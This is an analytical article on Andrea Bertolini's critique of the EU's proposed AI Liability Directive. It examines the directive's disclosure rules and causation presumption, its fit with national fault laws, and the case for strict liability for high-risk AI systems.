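# Andrea Bertolini's critique of the proposed EU AI Liability Directive

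## The 2022 proposal and Bertolini's tests for a liability rule

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 to help people win compensation when an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms them. The directive would have kept each member state's rules on fault but made it easier to prove a case under them. The EU never adopted it, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. That July the European Parliament published *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study of the proposal by Andrea Bertolini, who teaches private law at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa. Bertolini concluded that the directive would have done little for victims and risked driving national laws further apart. He opposed withdrawing it without a replacement, thought adopting it unchanged would be even worse, and recommended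 strict liability for high-risk AI systems.

The Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs requested the study, but the opinions in it are Bertolini's own and do not necessarily represent the Parliament's position.

### Fault, reversed burden and strict liability

Civil liability determines who pays for an accident. Suppose a restaurant's delivery robot runs into a pedestrian and breaks her wrist. She bears the loss herself unless a liability rule shifts it to someone else, which happens only under certain conditions.

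Fault-based liability is the general rule in every member state. A claimant must prove damage, fault and causality (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2023). The pedestrian therefore has to show that she was hurt, that the restaurant was careless (for example, by skipping a software update) and that this carelessness caused the collision. If she cannot find out what the restaurant did wrong, she gets no compensation.

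With a reversed burden of proof, liability still depends on fault, but the restaurant has to prove that it took proper care. It might show that it chose a suitable robot, supervised it and installed every update. If the court accepts this, the pedestrian again gets no compensation.

Under strict liability, the pedestrian must prove that she was injured and that the robot contributed to the injury. The restaurant must then pay, however careful it was, unless it has a narrow defence such as force majeure, an extraordinary outside event.

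The European Commission chose rebuttable presumptions as "the least interventionist tool", according to the memorandum that opens its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Under a rebuttable presumption, the court takes a fact as true until the defendant disproves it, but usually only after the claimant has proved something else. The Commission declined to reverse the burden of proof because it feared that a higher liability risk would hamper innovation.

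### The package of September 2022

The AI Liability Directive was proposed alongside a revision of the 1985 Product Liability Directive, under which a producer pays for harm from a defective product even if the producer was not at fault. The revision became law in October 2024 and now covers software, but it applies only to producers and to certain types of damage, mainly to individuals. The AI Liability Directive was meant to cover other claims under national law, mostly fault-based, against any person, for any type of damage and by any type of victim, including companies. If the robot had a design defect, the pedestrian would sue its manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. If the restaurant had neglected the robot, she would sue the restaurant under national law, with help from the AI Liability Directive.

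The proposal would have helped claimants in two ways. A court could order a company that supplied or used a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. Under certain conditions, the court would also presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output or its failure to produce one.

The European Commission justified the proposal on two grounds. First, AI systems are complex, autonomous and opaque, so victims may find it prohibitively expensive to identify who is liable and prove their case, and some will not sue at all. Second, if national courts and parliaments each adapt their own rules, companies will face 27 different liability regimes. Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal had already mentioned liability initiatives in their AI strategies. The Commission estimated that harmonised rules would add about €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI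 market.

### From operator liability to the AI Act

Bertolini places this proposal in the middle of what he calls "a great reversal" in European policy. In his account, the EU started with binding rules on liability and voluntary principles for everything else, and ended with the opposite.

The process began in February 2017, when the Parliament adopted a resolution on robotics. It called for strict or risk-based liability for those who control and benefit from robots, along with compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Ethical guidelines and codes of conduct would stay voluntary. In November 2019 an expert group set up by the Commission recommended that the operator of a technology, meaning whoever benefits from its operation and controls its risks, should be liable without fault. On 20 October 2020 the Parliament turned the idea into a draft regulation. Operators of high-risk AI systems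 would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance, while operators of all other AI systems would be liable unless they proved that they had taken care.

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, the regulation that now governs AI systems in the EU. The Act imposes duties before any harm occurs. Companies must assess and document a high-risk system before selling it and monitor it afterwards. The Act has no harmonised rules on compensation. Bertolini sees the 2022 liability proposal as an intermediate step in the reversal. In his view, the reversal was completed when the AI Act was adopted and the Commission planned to abandon the AI Liability Directive.

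The order of events supports Bertolini, but he overstates the case when he writes that the AI Liability Directive "radically departed from the advice rendered by all experts" whom the Commission and Parliament had heard. Of the six expert reports he compares, the first, a 2018 evaluation by Ernst & Young and others, saw no need for reform, and the second did not discuss a separate strict liability rule for new technologies. The other four favoured such a rule, but one is his own 2020 study and another dates from 2024, two years after the proposal. By his count, four of the six reports supported presumptions of some kind, so the Commission did take up part of the advice.

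The Commission planned to start with the rules on proof and to consider in a second stage whether strict liability, perhaps with compulsory insurance, would suit some situations better. In an earlier public consultation, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions had strongly supported harmonised strict liability with insurance, but most of the businesses that replied considered strict liability disproportionate. The proposal was a compromise between these positions, and it postponed the question of strict liability, which Bertolini thinks matters most.

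### Bertolini's earlier writings

Bertolini directs EURA, a centre at Sant'Anna for research on the regulation of robotics and AI, and has advised the Parliament on liability for years. His study for the Committee on Legal Affairs, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2020), has the same main title as the 2025 study. It proposed a "risk management approach", which makes the party best able to control and manage a technology's risk strictly liable and gives the victim a single entry point for litigation. In the robot example, the law might make the restaurant strictly liable. The pedestrian would sue only the restaurant, which could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or the software company. A year later, *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Bertolini and Episcopo, 2021) critically assessed the 2019 expert report.

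Bertolini (2022) next criticised the Parliament's 2020 draft in *Artificial Intelligence does not exist!*, later published in Spanish as *¡La inteligencia artificial no existe!* (2025). He noted that capital markets, toothbrushes, cars and the medical profession all have separate liability rules, and he saw no reason to merge them just because each field now uses some form of AI. He also called the division between high-risk and low-risk applications artificial and insufficient. He gave the example of a doctor whose diagnostic software wrongly clears a patient with cancer. As he read the draft, the software would not count as high-risk, the doctor would be its operator, and the doctor would have to disprove fault. In a country where patients must normally prove a doctor's fault, a doctor who used the software would be in a weaker legal position than a colleague who did not, so doctors would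 have a reason to avoid it.

Bertolini at first published little on the Commission's proposal itself. His centre noted the two new proposals in EURA's volume of policy papers, *Regulating Advanced Technologies*, and promised to update its liability chapter after a panel at its 2022 conference. The current chapter, Limongelli and Bertolini (2022), *AI & Civil Liability*, deals with the Parliament's draft. His Italian book *Intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità civile*, dated 2024 and on sale from January 2025, covers the emerging European framework as a whole. According to its blurb, the book discusses weaknesses and contradictions in the new rules. The blurb also repeats the argument that a self-driving car, an exoskeleton and a large language model cannot all come under the same regime.

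None of this suggests that Bertolini ever favoured the Commission's approach, but his view of risk classes did change. In 2022 he thought any attempt to determine objectively which applications are high-risk was bound to fail for lack of statistics on new technologies, though he accepted that strict rules suit the fields where AI creates greater risks. In 2025 he recommends strict liability for high-risk systems as a class. The AI Act, which became law in between and legally defines that class, probably explains some of the change. His other positions stayed the same. In his 2022 chapter he already recommended putting compensation before the search for fault, making one party strictly liable and leaving accident prevention to safety regulation.

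### What a good liability rule should do

Bertolini thinks supporters and opponents of new rules for AI are asking the wrong question when they argue over whether the law has a gap. If someone invented a time machine overnight and it injured a user the next day, he writes, a judge could still decide the case without any law on time travel, by applying the general rules on fault. The absence of a special rule therefore does not prove that victims lack protection.

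General rules may exist and still be inadequate. They are flexible enough to cover even a time machine, but that flexibility makes it hard to foresee what a court will decide. Two courts, especially in different countries, may treat the same accident differently. Bertolini would therefore ask whether a new rule would work better than the existing ones and whether it would reduce fragmentation, meaning different rules or results for similar cases across member states. The Commission was also worried about courts adapting old rules case by case, so it and Bertolini agree on much of the problem but disagree about the solution.

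The 2025 study has four main tests for a liability rule:

- Victims should actually receive compensation.
- Litigation and administration should cost little.
- Companies and victims should be able to predict the result.
- Similar cases should end alike in every member state.

The first three tests are closely linked. If the restaurant knows it must pay for every injury its robot causes, it can estimate the cost, insure against it and include the premium in the price of a delivery. The customers who benefit from the robot then pay for the harm it does. The injured pedestrian has less to litigate about, and Bertolini argues that people who expect compensation will be more willing to accept the technology. The fourth test reflects his concern about the European market. Germany passed a law on automated driving in 2021, and Italy had a broader AI bill before parliament when he was writing. He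 expects such national solutions to be very hard to harmonise once they are in place.

He goes further and claims that liability rules cannot, by definition, increase costs, since a company pays only for the damage it causes. By contrast, he cites an average initial compliance cost of €400,000 per company for the AI Act, plus yearly fees of €20,000 to €100,000. His claim about liability rules holds for society as a whole, because the broken wrist costs something whoever pays for it, but not for the restaurant, which under strict liability would pay for accidents that the pedestrian now pays for herself. The Commission was trying to avoid this increase in exposure.

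Bertolini ranks compensation above deterrence, the use of liability to make people take care in advance, for two reasons. First, he holds that a fault-based rule is best for deterrence, because it rewards a defendant for meeting the required standard, while a truly strict rule is best for compensation. A legislator who pursues both with a single rule will fully achieve neither. Second, he reads law and economics research as finding no measurable effect of product liability on investment in safety. Lawsuits are slow and uncertain, while damage to a company's reputation hurts it immediately. After two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which investigators traced to a design defect in its flight control system, the market reacted as soon as the news spread. He would leave prevention to reputation and product safety law.

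The European Commission, by contrast, counted on liability as an economic incentive to obey safety rules. Bertolini's own position is not entirely consistent. When he warns against fragmentation, he says that liability rules influence product design as much as safety regulation does, and that different national rules could lead companies to sell different products in different countries. This fits his doubts about incentives only if liability affects which products companies develop but hardly affects how much they spend on making them safe. The Boeing case is also an easy one for his argument, because plane crashes are widely reported. A person whom a faulty program wrongly turns down for a job may never learn of the error, and then the company's reputation will not suffer.

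Bertolini concludes from these tests that some rules are worse than none. The original Product Liability Directive disappointed him in nearly every respect. Few victims used it, and courts often preferred national law; Italian courts, for instance, could apply a stricter article of the civil code. Yet he does not consider it harmful, because it formed a separate regime with a clear scope and did not change the general rules on fault. He would reject a rule whose scope is vague, or one that overlaps with existing law without settling which prevails, because such a rule adds to the uncertainty it was supposed to remove.

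## What an injured person would have had to prove

Bertolini applies his tests to the AI Liability Directive by asking how much easier it would have made a victim's lawsuit. The pedestrian with the broken wrist would still have sued the restaurant under national fault rules, but Article 3 would have helped her obtain evidence, and Article 4 would have spared her proving one link in the chain between the restaurant's carelessness and her injury. In the proposal's terms, the robot's behaviour is an "output" of the AI system, such as a command to turn left.

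### Obtaining the evidence

Article 3 of the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) covered only high-risk AI systems. The AI Act obliges companies to keep documentation and logs for these systems but gives injured people no right to see them. The Commission did not want to push the makers of less risky systems into keeping similar records.

It may be unclear, however, whether a system is high-risk. Bertolini points out that a manufacturer can document its own conclusion that its system is not high-risk, and that no official procedure leads to a final decision. Different courts could therefore classify the same robot differently, and the pedestrian might first have to dispute its classification.

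If the robot did count as high-risk, a court could order its provider or its deployer to disclose evidence. ("Deployer" replaces the 2022 text's "user" in the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), a version updated to match the final AI Act.) To get an order before suing, the pedestrian would have had to ask the company for the evidence and be refused. After she sued, the court could order disclosure only if she had made "all proportionate attempts" to gather the evidence from the defendant.

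Bertolini treats these attempts as a condition for every order. He objects that proving them would make the case longer and more expensive, and would give an unwilling company another chance to obstruct a weaker opponent. But according to the European Commission's explanatory memorandum, the condition applies only when a claimant wants evidence from a company she is not suing. The legal scholars Li and Schütte read it the same way in *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*. On their view, the pedestrian could ask the court directly for the restaurant's records, but would have to try to get the evidence from the restaurant before turning to the manufacturer. The article itself does not state this limit, and Ziosi, Mökander and colleagues (2023), in *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD)*, read it much as Bertolini does. Better drafting could have resolved this part of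 his objection.

A person who had not yet sued also had to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Bertolini considers this a formidable task for someone who may lack the relevant information or be unable to understand it. Kullas and Harta (2024), in *AI Liability*, a policy brief for the Centre for European Policy in Freiburg, also criticise the proposal for leaving "plausible" undefined. They note, however, that in 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a certain probability, based on concrete evidence, was enough to meet a similar requirement in competition law. By that standard, a medical report and a video of the collision would probably suffice for the pedestrian, but a job applicant rejected by a recruitment program might have nothing comparable.

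The court then had to limit disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate, and to weigh the company's interest in protecting its trade secrets. It could restrict who saw a confidential document or attended a hearing, and the company had to have a legal remedy against the order. Bertolini expects delays because a company can contest each of these assessments. He also fears that a company could hand over so much material that the victim cannot find the important parts or afford to analyse them. He makes both points about a similar rule in the revised Product Liability Directive and extends them to Article 3.

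His concern about delay is well founded, since the proposed directive guaranteed companies a way to challenge an order. The risk of companies sending too much material is smaller, because the European Commission wanted courts to order only the relevant parts of records or data sets. A judge could have asked for the robot's log from the hour of the accident, for example. But that limit mainly protects companies from sweeping requests and would not necessarily stop them from sending too much.

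If the restaurant disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, though the restaurant could rebut this presumption. A company outside the lawsuit would face no such presumption, and Li and Schütte conclude that a claimant could do nothing more if the company refused to obey an order. This may be too pessimistic, because the proposal left national courts free to enforce their orders by other means, but the result would then depend on national law.

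Bertolini calls it "arbitrary and unjustified" that the sanction covers only fault, when causation may be just as hard to prove or harder. But the sanction can also help with causation, because a presumed breach satisfies the first condition of Article 4. A restaurant that hid its records could therefore end up facing a presumption about causation as well. The pedestrian would still have to prove that the robot's output caused her injury.

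### Linking the fault to the injury

Article 4 divided causation into two links, one from the defendant's fault to the AI system's output and another from the output to the damage. The court would presume the first link if three conditions were met:

1. The claimant proved, or the court presumed under Article 3, that the defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
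2. It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output, or the system's failure to produce one.
3. The claimant proved that the output, or the failure to produce one, had caused the damage.

Suppose the delivery robot's instructions limit it to one district, but the restaurant sends it elsewhere and it turns into the pedestrian, breaking her wrist. The European Commission gave a similar example, in which a system causes damage outside its permitted area. The instructions were meant to prevent injuries, and breaching them could easily have affected the robot's steering. The pedestrian would have to prove the breach and show that the robot's movement injured her, but not how the unfamiliar streets had led the software to turn. The restaurant could answer that its breach could not have caused the accident. If its only fault had been failing to file a document with an authority,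 the presumption would not apply.

The Commission eased the proof of this first link because even an expert may find it hard to establish. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) uses a set of cases to examine the difficulties an expert would face in proving fault or a defect when the defendant cooperates by supplying documentation, training data and logs. It traces these difficulties to features of certain AI systems, including opacity and unpredictability. Disclosure alone might therefore not have been enough.

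The rules differed according to the risk class of the system:

| | High-risk systems | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure under Article 3 | Available | Not available |
| Breach by a provider | One of five listed breaches of the AI Act | Any relevant duty under EU or national law |
| Breach by a deployer | Two listed breaches of the AI Act, and possibly others | Any relevant duty under EU or national law |
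| Use of the presumption | Unless the defendant shows that the claimant can reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise | Only if the court finds the link excessively difficult to prove |

The five breaches listed for providers concerned training data quality, transparency, human oversight, technical reliability (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) and prompt correction of faults. A court judging them would also have to consider how the provider had managed risks throughout the system's life. Bertolini finds these provisions convoluted and open to wide discretion. The breaches listed for deployers were failing to use or monitor the system according to its instructions, and feeding it data irrelevant to its purpose.

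Bertolini would have removed the provisions on systems that are not high-risk, since most of these systems are harmless and the extra rules would leave even more to interpretation. Kullas and Harta agree that "excessively difficult" needed a definition, but they suggest considering disclosure for all AI systems, because victims of less risky systems also struggle to obtain evidence.

### The car and the parked vehicle

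Bertolini considers the division of causation into two links artificial. He thinks it rests on a mistaken belief that seeing how a system's behaviour caused harm is easier than finding out why the system behaved that way. When a person and a machine share a task, it can be hard to tell which of them caused an accident.

He gives the example of a car whose driver can switch an autonomous mode on and off. The car leaves the road in a bend and hits a parked vehicle. A component or the steering system may have failed. The driver may have turned the autonomous mode off and steered badly, or may have ignored a warning to take over. The owner of the parked vehicle wants to use the presumption and must therefore prove that the AI system's output caused the damage. Bertolini sees two ways to read this condition:

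- **The whole car is the AI system.** It left the road and hit the parked vehicle, so the owner has met the condition without explaining what the driver did.
- **The driver's part counts separately.** The owner must show that the car left the road because of the driving system and not because of the driver. She has then had to prove the entire causal link.

Only the first reading would help the owner much. Bertolini objects that it would come close to strict liability, because the provider or deployer would answer for every accident that happened while the technology was in use, including those it did not cause. This overstates the effect, because the owner would still need a breach of duty that had probably influenced the car's output, and the defendant could rebut the presumption. If the driver was on a private trip, Article 4 also required that the driver had materially interfered with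 the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so.

The text also permits a reading between these two. Article 4 refers to damage from an output, so the owner might only have to show that the automated system was steering when the car left the road, not why it steered off. If the car counted as high-risk, she could ask for its log under Article 3, and the log might show whether the system was steering. It would help less if the system and the driver had both contributed to the accident, for instance if the system gave a late warning and the driver reacted slowly.

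On the second reading, the owner must untangle the causes of the accident before she can use a presumption that was supposed to spare her this work, which Bertolini calls circular. However, the proposal required her to prove that the output caused the damage, while the court would presume something different, that the fault caused the output. His objection therefore depends on cases in which nobody can establish that the output caused the damage without also investigating whether the fault caused the output. Shared control of a car can produce such cases, but a delivery robot that travels on its own and runs into someone usually will not.

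Li and Schütte find a similar paradox in the disclosure rules. A victim could use them only if an AI system had caused the damage, but might need the disclosed evidence to find out whether one had. Article 3 reduced this problem by requiring only a plausible claim about a system "suspected of having caused damage". The proposal offered no disclosure for systems outside the high-risk class, and a victim without evidence about the output of such a system could not have relied on the presumption.

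### Which breaches would have counted

Bertolini also argues that the presumption would have applied in few cases. He distinguishes three scenarios:

- **A general duty.** The defendant uses an AI system and breaks a rule that is not specific to AI, such as a traffic rule or a professional standard. He concludes that the victim cannot use the presumption.
- **An AI-specific duty.** The defendant breaks an obligation under the AI Act or related legislation. The victim can use the presumption if she meets the other conditions.
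- **No AI-specific breach.** The defendant complies with the rules on AI, and the damage results from other people's conduct or outside factors. The victim cannot use the presumption.

His conclusion about general duties does not fit the text. Article 4(1)(a) required a breach of "a duty of care laid down in Union or national law" and did not limit this to rules about AI. In the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's provisions, the European Commission gave traffic rules as an example of duties that apply whether or not anyone uses AI. For systems outside the high-risk class, breaking a traffic rule could therefore lead to the presumption.

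Bertolini treats the lists of breaches in Article 4 as complete. He is right about providers of high-risk systems, because Article 4(2) allowed the presumption against them "only where" the claimant had proved one of the five listed breaches. The position of deployers is less clear, because Article 4(3) uses "where" without "only", and under recital 26 a breach of other duties under EU or national law may also establish a deployer's fault. Li and Schütte nevertheless agree with Bertolini that the list for deployers is complete. The wording and the recital favour the broader reading, but a court might have disagreed.

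This matters because his examples of general duties (traffic rules and professional standards) mostly bind the people who use AI systems. The presumption would probably have applied to more of these cases than he allows, though the second condition would still have excluded many of them. The restaurant's breach could well have influenced the robot's behaviour if it had sent the robot onto a road closed to robots, but probably not if it had merely parked its van illegally nearby. The third scenario is a consequence of fault-based liability in general.

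### When the tools would have been worth using

Even a victim who qualified for the presumption might have decided against using it. Bertolini argues that its costs are certain while its benefit is limited and uncertain, since the defendant can still rebut it. He expects disclosure to be useful only in "high-stake litigation" where the claimant has no better rule available. A simplified calculation shows the logic. A tool is worth using only if

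added chance of winning × damages > cost of using the tool.

Suppose, with invented figures, that using disclosure and the presumption together raises a claimant's chance of winning from 40% to 60% and adds €5,000 in legal and expert fees. The increase is worth 20% of the claim on average, so it covers the fees only if the claim is at least €25,000. For a claim of €10,000, the increase is worth €2,000, which leaves her €3,000 worse off on average. For a claim of €500,000, it is worth €100,000, twenty times the added fees.

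The result depends heavily on the figures. If the extra work cost only €1,000, it would be worth doing even for the smaller claim. Bertolini does not measure what the tools would cost or how often they would change a verdict. He relies partly on experience with the original Product Liability Directive, citing an evaluation in which claimants used national contract and tort rules in 20% of the cases that the directive could have covered. That figure concerns a different law and does not show how much cost influenced the claimants' choice of rules.

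His point about better rules is easier to confirm. Li and Schütte note that in Germany the keeper of a vehicle is strictly liable for accidents. The owner of the parked vehicle could sue the keeper there without proving fault, and would have little reason to use the AI Liability Directive unless she wanted to sue someone else.

The proposal would also have partly addressed the problem of small claims by allowing representative actions, in which an organisation sues on behalf of many victims. Fifty people with claims of €10,000 each could then share the cost of one disclosure order. Bertolini recommends class actions to keep the costs of product liability cases in proportion. They are much better suited to cases where a recruitment program wrongs hundreds of applicants in the same way than to a single collision with a robot.

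### The case for disclosure and presumptions

The European Commission aimed only to give victims of AI the same protection as people harmed in other ways, whereas Bertolini asks whether victims would receive compensation cheaply and predictably. Requiring the pedestrian to prove that the robot hit her meets the Commission's standard, because she would have to prove the same about a bicycle. The Commission meant the presumption to remove only the additional difficulty of explaining what happened inside the software.

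Disclosure was supposed to show victims whom to sue and what had gone wrong. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2022) gives the example of a company that operates delivery drones and ignores the instructions for use. The injured person sees only a falling drone, while the company has the records. The Commission also expected disclosure to rule out wrongly suspected defendants and to give companies another reason to keep the records that the AI Act requires.

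Ziosi and colleagues accept that in theory these tools should close both a liability gap (the difficulty of assigning responsibility) and an information gap between victims and companies, but they doubt that this would happen in practice. A woman who never sees an advertisement for a better-paid job may not suspect that an algorithm withheld it from her, so she will not ask for evidence. Someone who does obtain the documents may lack the technical and legal knowledge to interpret them. The burden would then shift from proving fault to obtaining and understanding the evidence. Their criticism supports Bertolini's view of the costs, but they recommend different remedies: simpler and more interpretable AI systems, and independent audits that could alert groups at risk.

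Kullas and Harta are more favourable. They consider the presumption appropriate because AI systems are complex and opaque, and they think its conditions strike a fair balance between helping claimants and preventing frivolous lawsuits. They also value disclosure before a lawsuit begins. The pedestrian can drop a case she would have lost if the restaurant's records show that it followed every instruction, and she has more reason to sue if they show a breach. Bertolini's cost argument leaves out the benefit of dropping a losing case. Even if a disclosure order doesn't improve her chance of winning, it may save both sides the price of a trial, and low litigation costs are one of his own tests.

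Kullas and Harta still did not want the EU to require every member state to allow disclosure requests before a lawsuit. A company might use such a request to learn about a competitor's product, since a request carries less financial risk than a lawsuit, and many countries had no comparable procedure. They would have let each member state decide whether to introduce one.

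## How the proposal would have fitted national laws on fault

The Commission presented disclosure and presumptions as rules about proof that every country could add to its law on fault without changing that law. But Bertolini argues that the presumption in Article 4 relied on a particular idea of fault, and that courts could not have applied the presumption without bringing this idea into legal systems that understand fault differently.

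### Two ideas of fault

Suppose again that the delivery robot must stay in one district. An update moves the boundary, but the restaurant's screen still shows the old map. An employee sends the robot into a street that is now off limits, where it knocks the pedestrian down.

A court that applies an objective notion of fault compares the restaurant's conduct with a rule. Here the restaurant broke the instructions, which required it to keep the robot inside the district. Bertolini traces this notion of fault to German law, where fault can mean breaching a duty to protect others from a danger (a *Verkehrspflicht*).

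A court that applies a subjective notion of fault, which Bertolini describes as the traditional one, first asks whether anyone could have known or done something that would have prevented the injury. If so, it asks whether the law could demand this of the particular defendant in the circumstances. The software company knew about the new boundary, so the first condition is met. But the court might decide that a small restaurant had no reason to distrust its own screen, in which case the restaurant would not be at fault.

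Bertolini also objects to the order of the inquiry. He writes that courts traditionally establish that the defendant's conduct caused the harm before they judge that conduct. Under Article 4, the claimant would have started with the breach and used it to obtain a presumption about causation, although a defendant can break a rule without causing the harm by doing so. The proposal partly addressed this concern, because the breach had to be reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output and the defendant could rebut the presumption.

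The European Commission wrote that its approach "does not touch on the definition of fundamental concepts like 'fault' or 'damage'". Article 1 left the definition of fault to national law, except for "what is provided for in Articles 3 and 4". A claimant could use the presumption only if the fault consisted in breaching a duty of care, which the proposal defined as a required standard of conduct. Bertolini is therefore right that Article 4 contained an objective notion of fault.

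That notion might not have displaced the national ones. Li and Schütte read the proposal as treating a breach of duty as fault only to presume the causal link. The claimant would still have had to prove fault as her own country defines it. In the example with the outdated map, the pedestrian could show a breach of the instructions and so qualify for the presumption. If her country requires personal blame, she could still lose, because the restaurant was not to blame for the map.

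This reading rebuts the charge that the directive would have rewritten national law, but it makes the directive less useful. A judge would have had to apply two notions of fault in one lawsuit, and claimants in countries with a subjective test would have gained less than claimants elsewhere. Li and Schütte conclude that the relief for claimants could be very limited and ask for clearer drafting.

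The conflict would probably not have arisen everywhere. Li and Schütte observe that national laws are moving towards a more objective concept of fault, and some of the scholarship Bertolini cites describes the same trend. Bertolini expects the conflict to be worst in fields such as medical malpractice, where he says courts must still assess the individual doctor's behaviour.

### The doctor and the diagnostic software

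Bertolini tests the directive with the example of a doctor who uses diagnostic software, as he had done with the Parliament's draft. Under the AI Act, the doctor would be the software's deployer, or possibly its provider if she had it made to her own specifications. Suppose the software misses a cancer on a scan and the doctor sends the patient home.

Bertolini sees two possible outcomes, both bad. Courts might decide that such harm always results from the doctor's decision, not the software's output, and so never apply the directive to doctors. Or they might always apply it, and then judge medical skill only by whether the doctor had followed the instructions for use. The law would again treat doctors who used AI differently from colleagues who did not. Courts could avoid both outcomes only by separating the machine's contribution from the doctor's, which he considers very difficult.

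In some of these cases, the Commission intended the outcome that Bertolini regards as a failure. According to recital 15, the directive did not need to cover damage caused by a human assessment followed by a human act or omission if the AI system "only provided information or advice". The Commission reasoned that such damage can be traced to a human decision, so proving causation is no harder than in a case without AI. If the doctor studied the scan herself and wrongly agreed with the software, the patient would have an ordinary malpractice claim.

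Li and Schütte do not think the recital would have excluded every claim about diagnostic software. They distinguish five claims that a patient might bring:

| Defendant | Ground for the claim | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Strict product liability | No |
| Provider | Fault | Yes |
| Hospital | Fault, such as poor supervision | Yes |
| Doctor | Wrong assessment based on the software's advice | No |
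| Doctor | Wrong use of the software, which led to inaccurate advice | Yes |

Their test is whether the defendant's fault affected the software's output. A doctor affects the output by uploading images the software cannot process, but not by misreading a correct report.

The wording of recital 15 does not fit this test perfectly. Suppose the doctor uploads unsuitable images, receives a false all-clear and relies on it. Her misuse affected the output, so Li and Schütte would apply the directive. But the software only gave advice, and the doctor made the decision that harmed the patient. Read literally, the recital would exclude a claim against the doctor, and perhaps one against the provider for careless design. The result would be clearer if the software closed cases without any doctor seeing them, because no human decision would come between the output and the harm. Courts could have disagreed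 about the cases in between, which supports Bertolini's point about uncertainty. Li and Schütte see a similar difficulty with self-driving cars, whose behaviour may depend on data about the driver's own habits.

Courts are much less likely to produce his other outcome, in which they judge the doctor only on whether she followed the instructions. Following them would have protected her from one ground for the presumption, but not from liability. If she overlooked an obvious tumour, the patient could still sue her under national malpractice law and prove causation in the usual way. On the broader reading of the rules for deployers, a breach of professional standards might also have supported the presumption. Doctors would still have been treated somewhat unequally, since only those who used AI could face the presumption. It was meant to offset a difficulty of proof that only AI creates.

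### Where national courts could have diverged

Bertolini thinks the directive would have produced the fragmentation the Commission wanted to prevent. One reason is the discretion it would have given judges. They could have read the rule on causation in very different ways, as in the car example, and they would also have decided when a claim was plausible and how much protection trade secrets deserved. Bertolini thinks that leaving such questions to individual judges, after a decade of debate had failed to settle them, amounts to giving up on regulation.

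The Court of Justice of the European Union could have narrowed these differences, because it is the final authority on interpreting EU law. Li and Schütte expected it to define phrases such as "all proportionate attempts". But they warned that a suitable case can take many years to reach the court, and that national law would still have governed causation.

Bertolini also worries that courts would classify the same product differently, because some providers judge for themselves whether their systems are exempt from the high-risk class. Article 6 of the AI Act treats a system as high-risk in two main cases. Either the system is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's approval under EU safety law, or it serves a listed purpose such as recruitment. The exemption covers only some systems with a listed purpose.

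He also doubts that the high-risk class reflects actual danger. Two industrial robots may work in similar settings and both use AI to avoid obstacles, yet one may need outside certification while the other's manufacturer can certify it itself. A liability rule tied to Article 6 could treat their victims differently although the robots are equally dangerous. The Commission can also change the list of high-risk uses.

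Under the AI Liability Directive, a provider facing a request for disclosure would have wanted its system outside the high-risk class. The same provider might have preferred its system to be inside that class when the court considered the presumption, because only five breaches would then have counted against it. Bertolini recommends an official procedure for certifying a system's class. His own plan needs one even more, because the classification would determine whether strict liability applies.

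In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even if the directive had been in force, a victim could not have relied on a breach of those duties until they applied.

The class of AI systems that are not high-risk has hardly any lower limit. Bertolini notes that the AI Act's definition of an AI system can include a smart toothbrush. Courts might disagree about whether a simple device contains AI, and he warns that as AI spreads into ordinary products, special rules for this class could "eventually replace most tort rules". The boundary is unclear, but his prediction overstates the effect of this proposal. The directive contained no liability rule that could replace a national one. It offered victims of these systems only the presumption of causation, and someone injured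 by a toothbrush would rarely have found causation difficult enough to prove to qualify for it.

Finally, claimants could have chosen a stricter national rule. Article 2050 of the Italian Civil Code makes anyone who causes harm through a dangerous activity liable for it, unless they prove they took every suitable measure to prevent it. If an Italian court accepted that running a delivery robot on a crowded pavement is dangerous, the pedestrian would not have to prove the restaurant's fault. In a country without such a rule, she would have to prove it, with whatever help the directive gave her. Bertolini adds that lawyers sometimes disagree about whether a national rule is strict or based on fault. Since the directive covered only fault-based claims, such disputes would have made its scope uncertain.

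Li and Schütte note that national laws also differ on whether an injured person who has a contract with the defendant can sue in tort, the law on harm outside contracts. In France she generally cannot, while in Germany she can choose between a contract claim and a tort claim. The directive would not have applied to contractual claims, so a customer hurt by the robot while collecting her meal might have been able to use it in Germany but not in France. A passer-by could have used it in both countries.

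### The precedent of the Product Liability Directive

Bertolini predicts that courts and claimants would have neglected the AI Liability Directive because they had neglected the 1985 Product Liability Directive. His main evidence is the 20% figure mentioned earlier, which comes from the 2018 evaluation by Ernst & Young and others. Elsewhere he describes it differently, as the share of judgments on accidents with defective products that courts based on contract law, general tort law or special liability rules. He also cites the evaluation's statement that courts sometimes used a different legal basis even when the claimant had invoked the 1985 directive. The figure therefore does not show how often victims themselves preferred national law.

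The data behind the evaluation were also incomplete. According to *EU Product Liability Directive still an adequate tool*, a summary by the law firm CMS, not every case had been published and few people responded to the field research. The evaluation found 798 claims between 2000 and 2016, of which 476 succeeded. Only 32% of disputes ended in court, while 46% were settled out of court, and a share of judgments is a poor guide to those settlements.

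Even if the figure is accurate, it means that courts applied the Product Liability Directive in about four out of five judgments, which is weak support for the prediction that they would largely have ignored its successor. The small number of claims, roughly 50 a year across the countries studied, is better evidence that victims found the directive unattractive, although unpublished cases make that number uncertain.

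A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the AI Liability Directive would have worked within national fault law. It was meant to help victims who sued under a national fault rule instead of the Product Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive could therefore have applied to some of the cases in the 20%, and only claims in contract or under strict liability would have fallen outside it.

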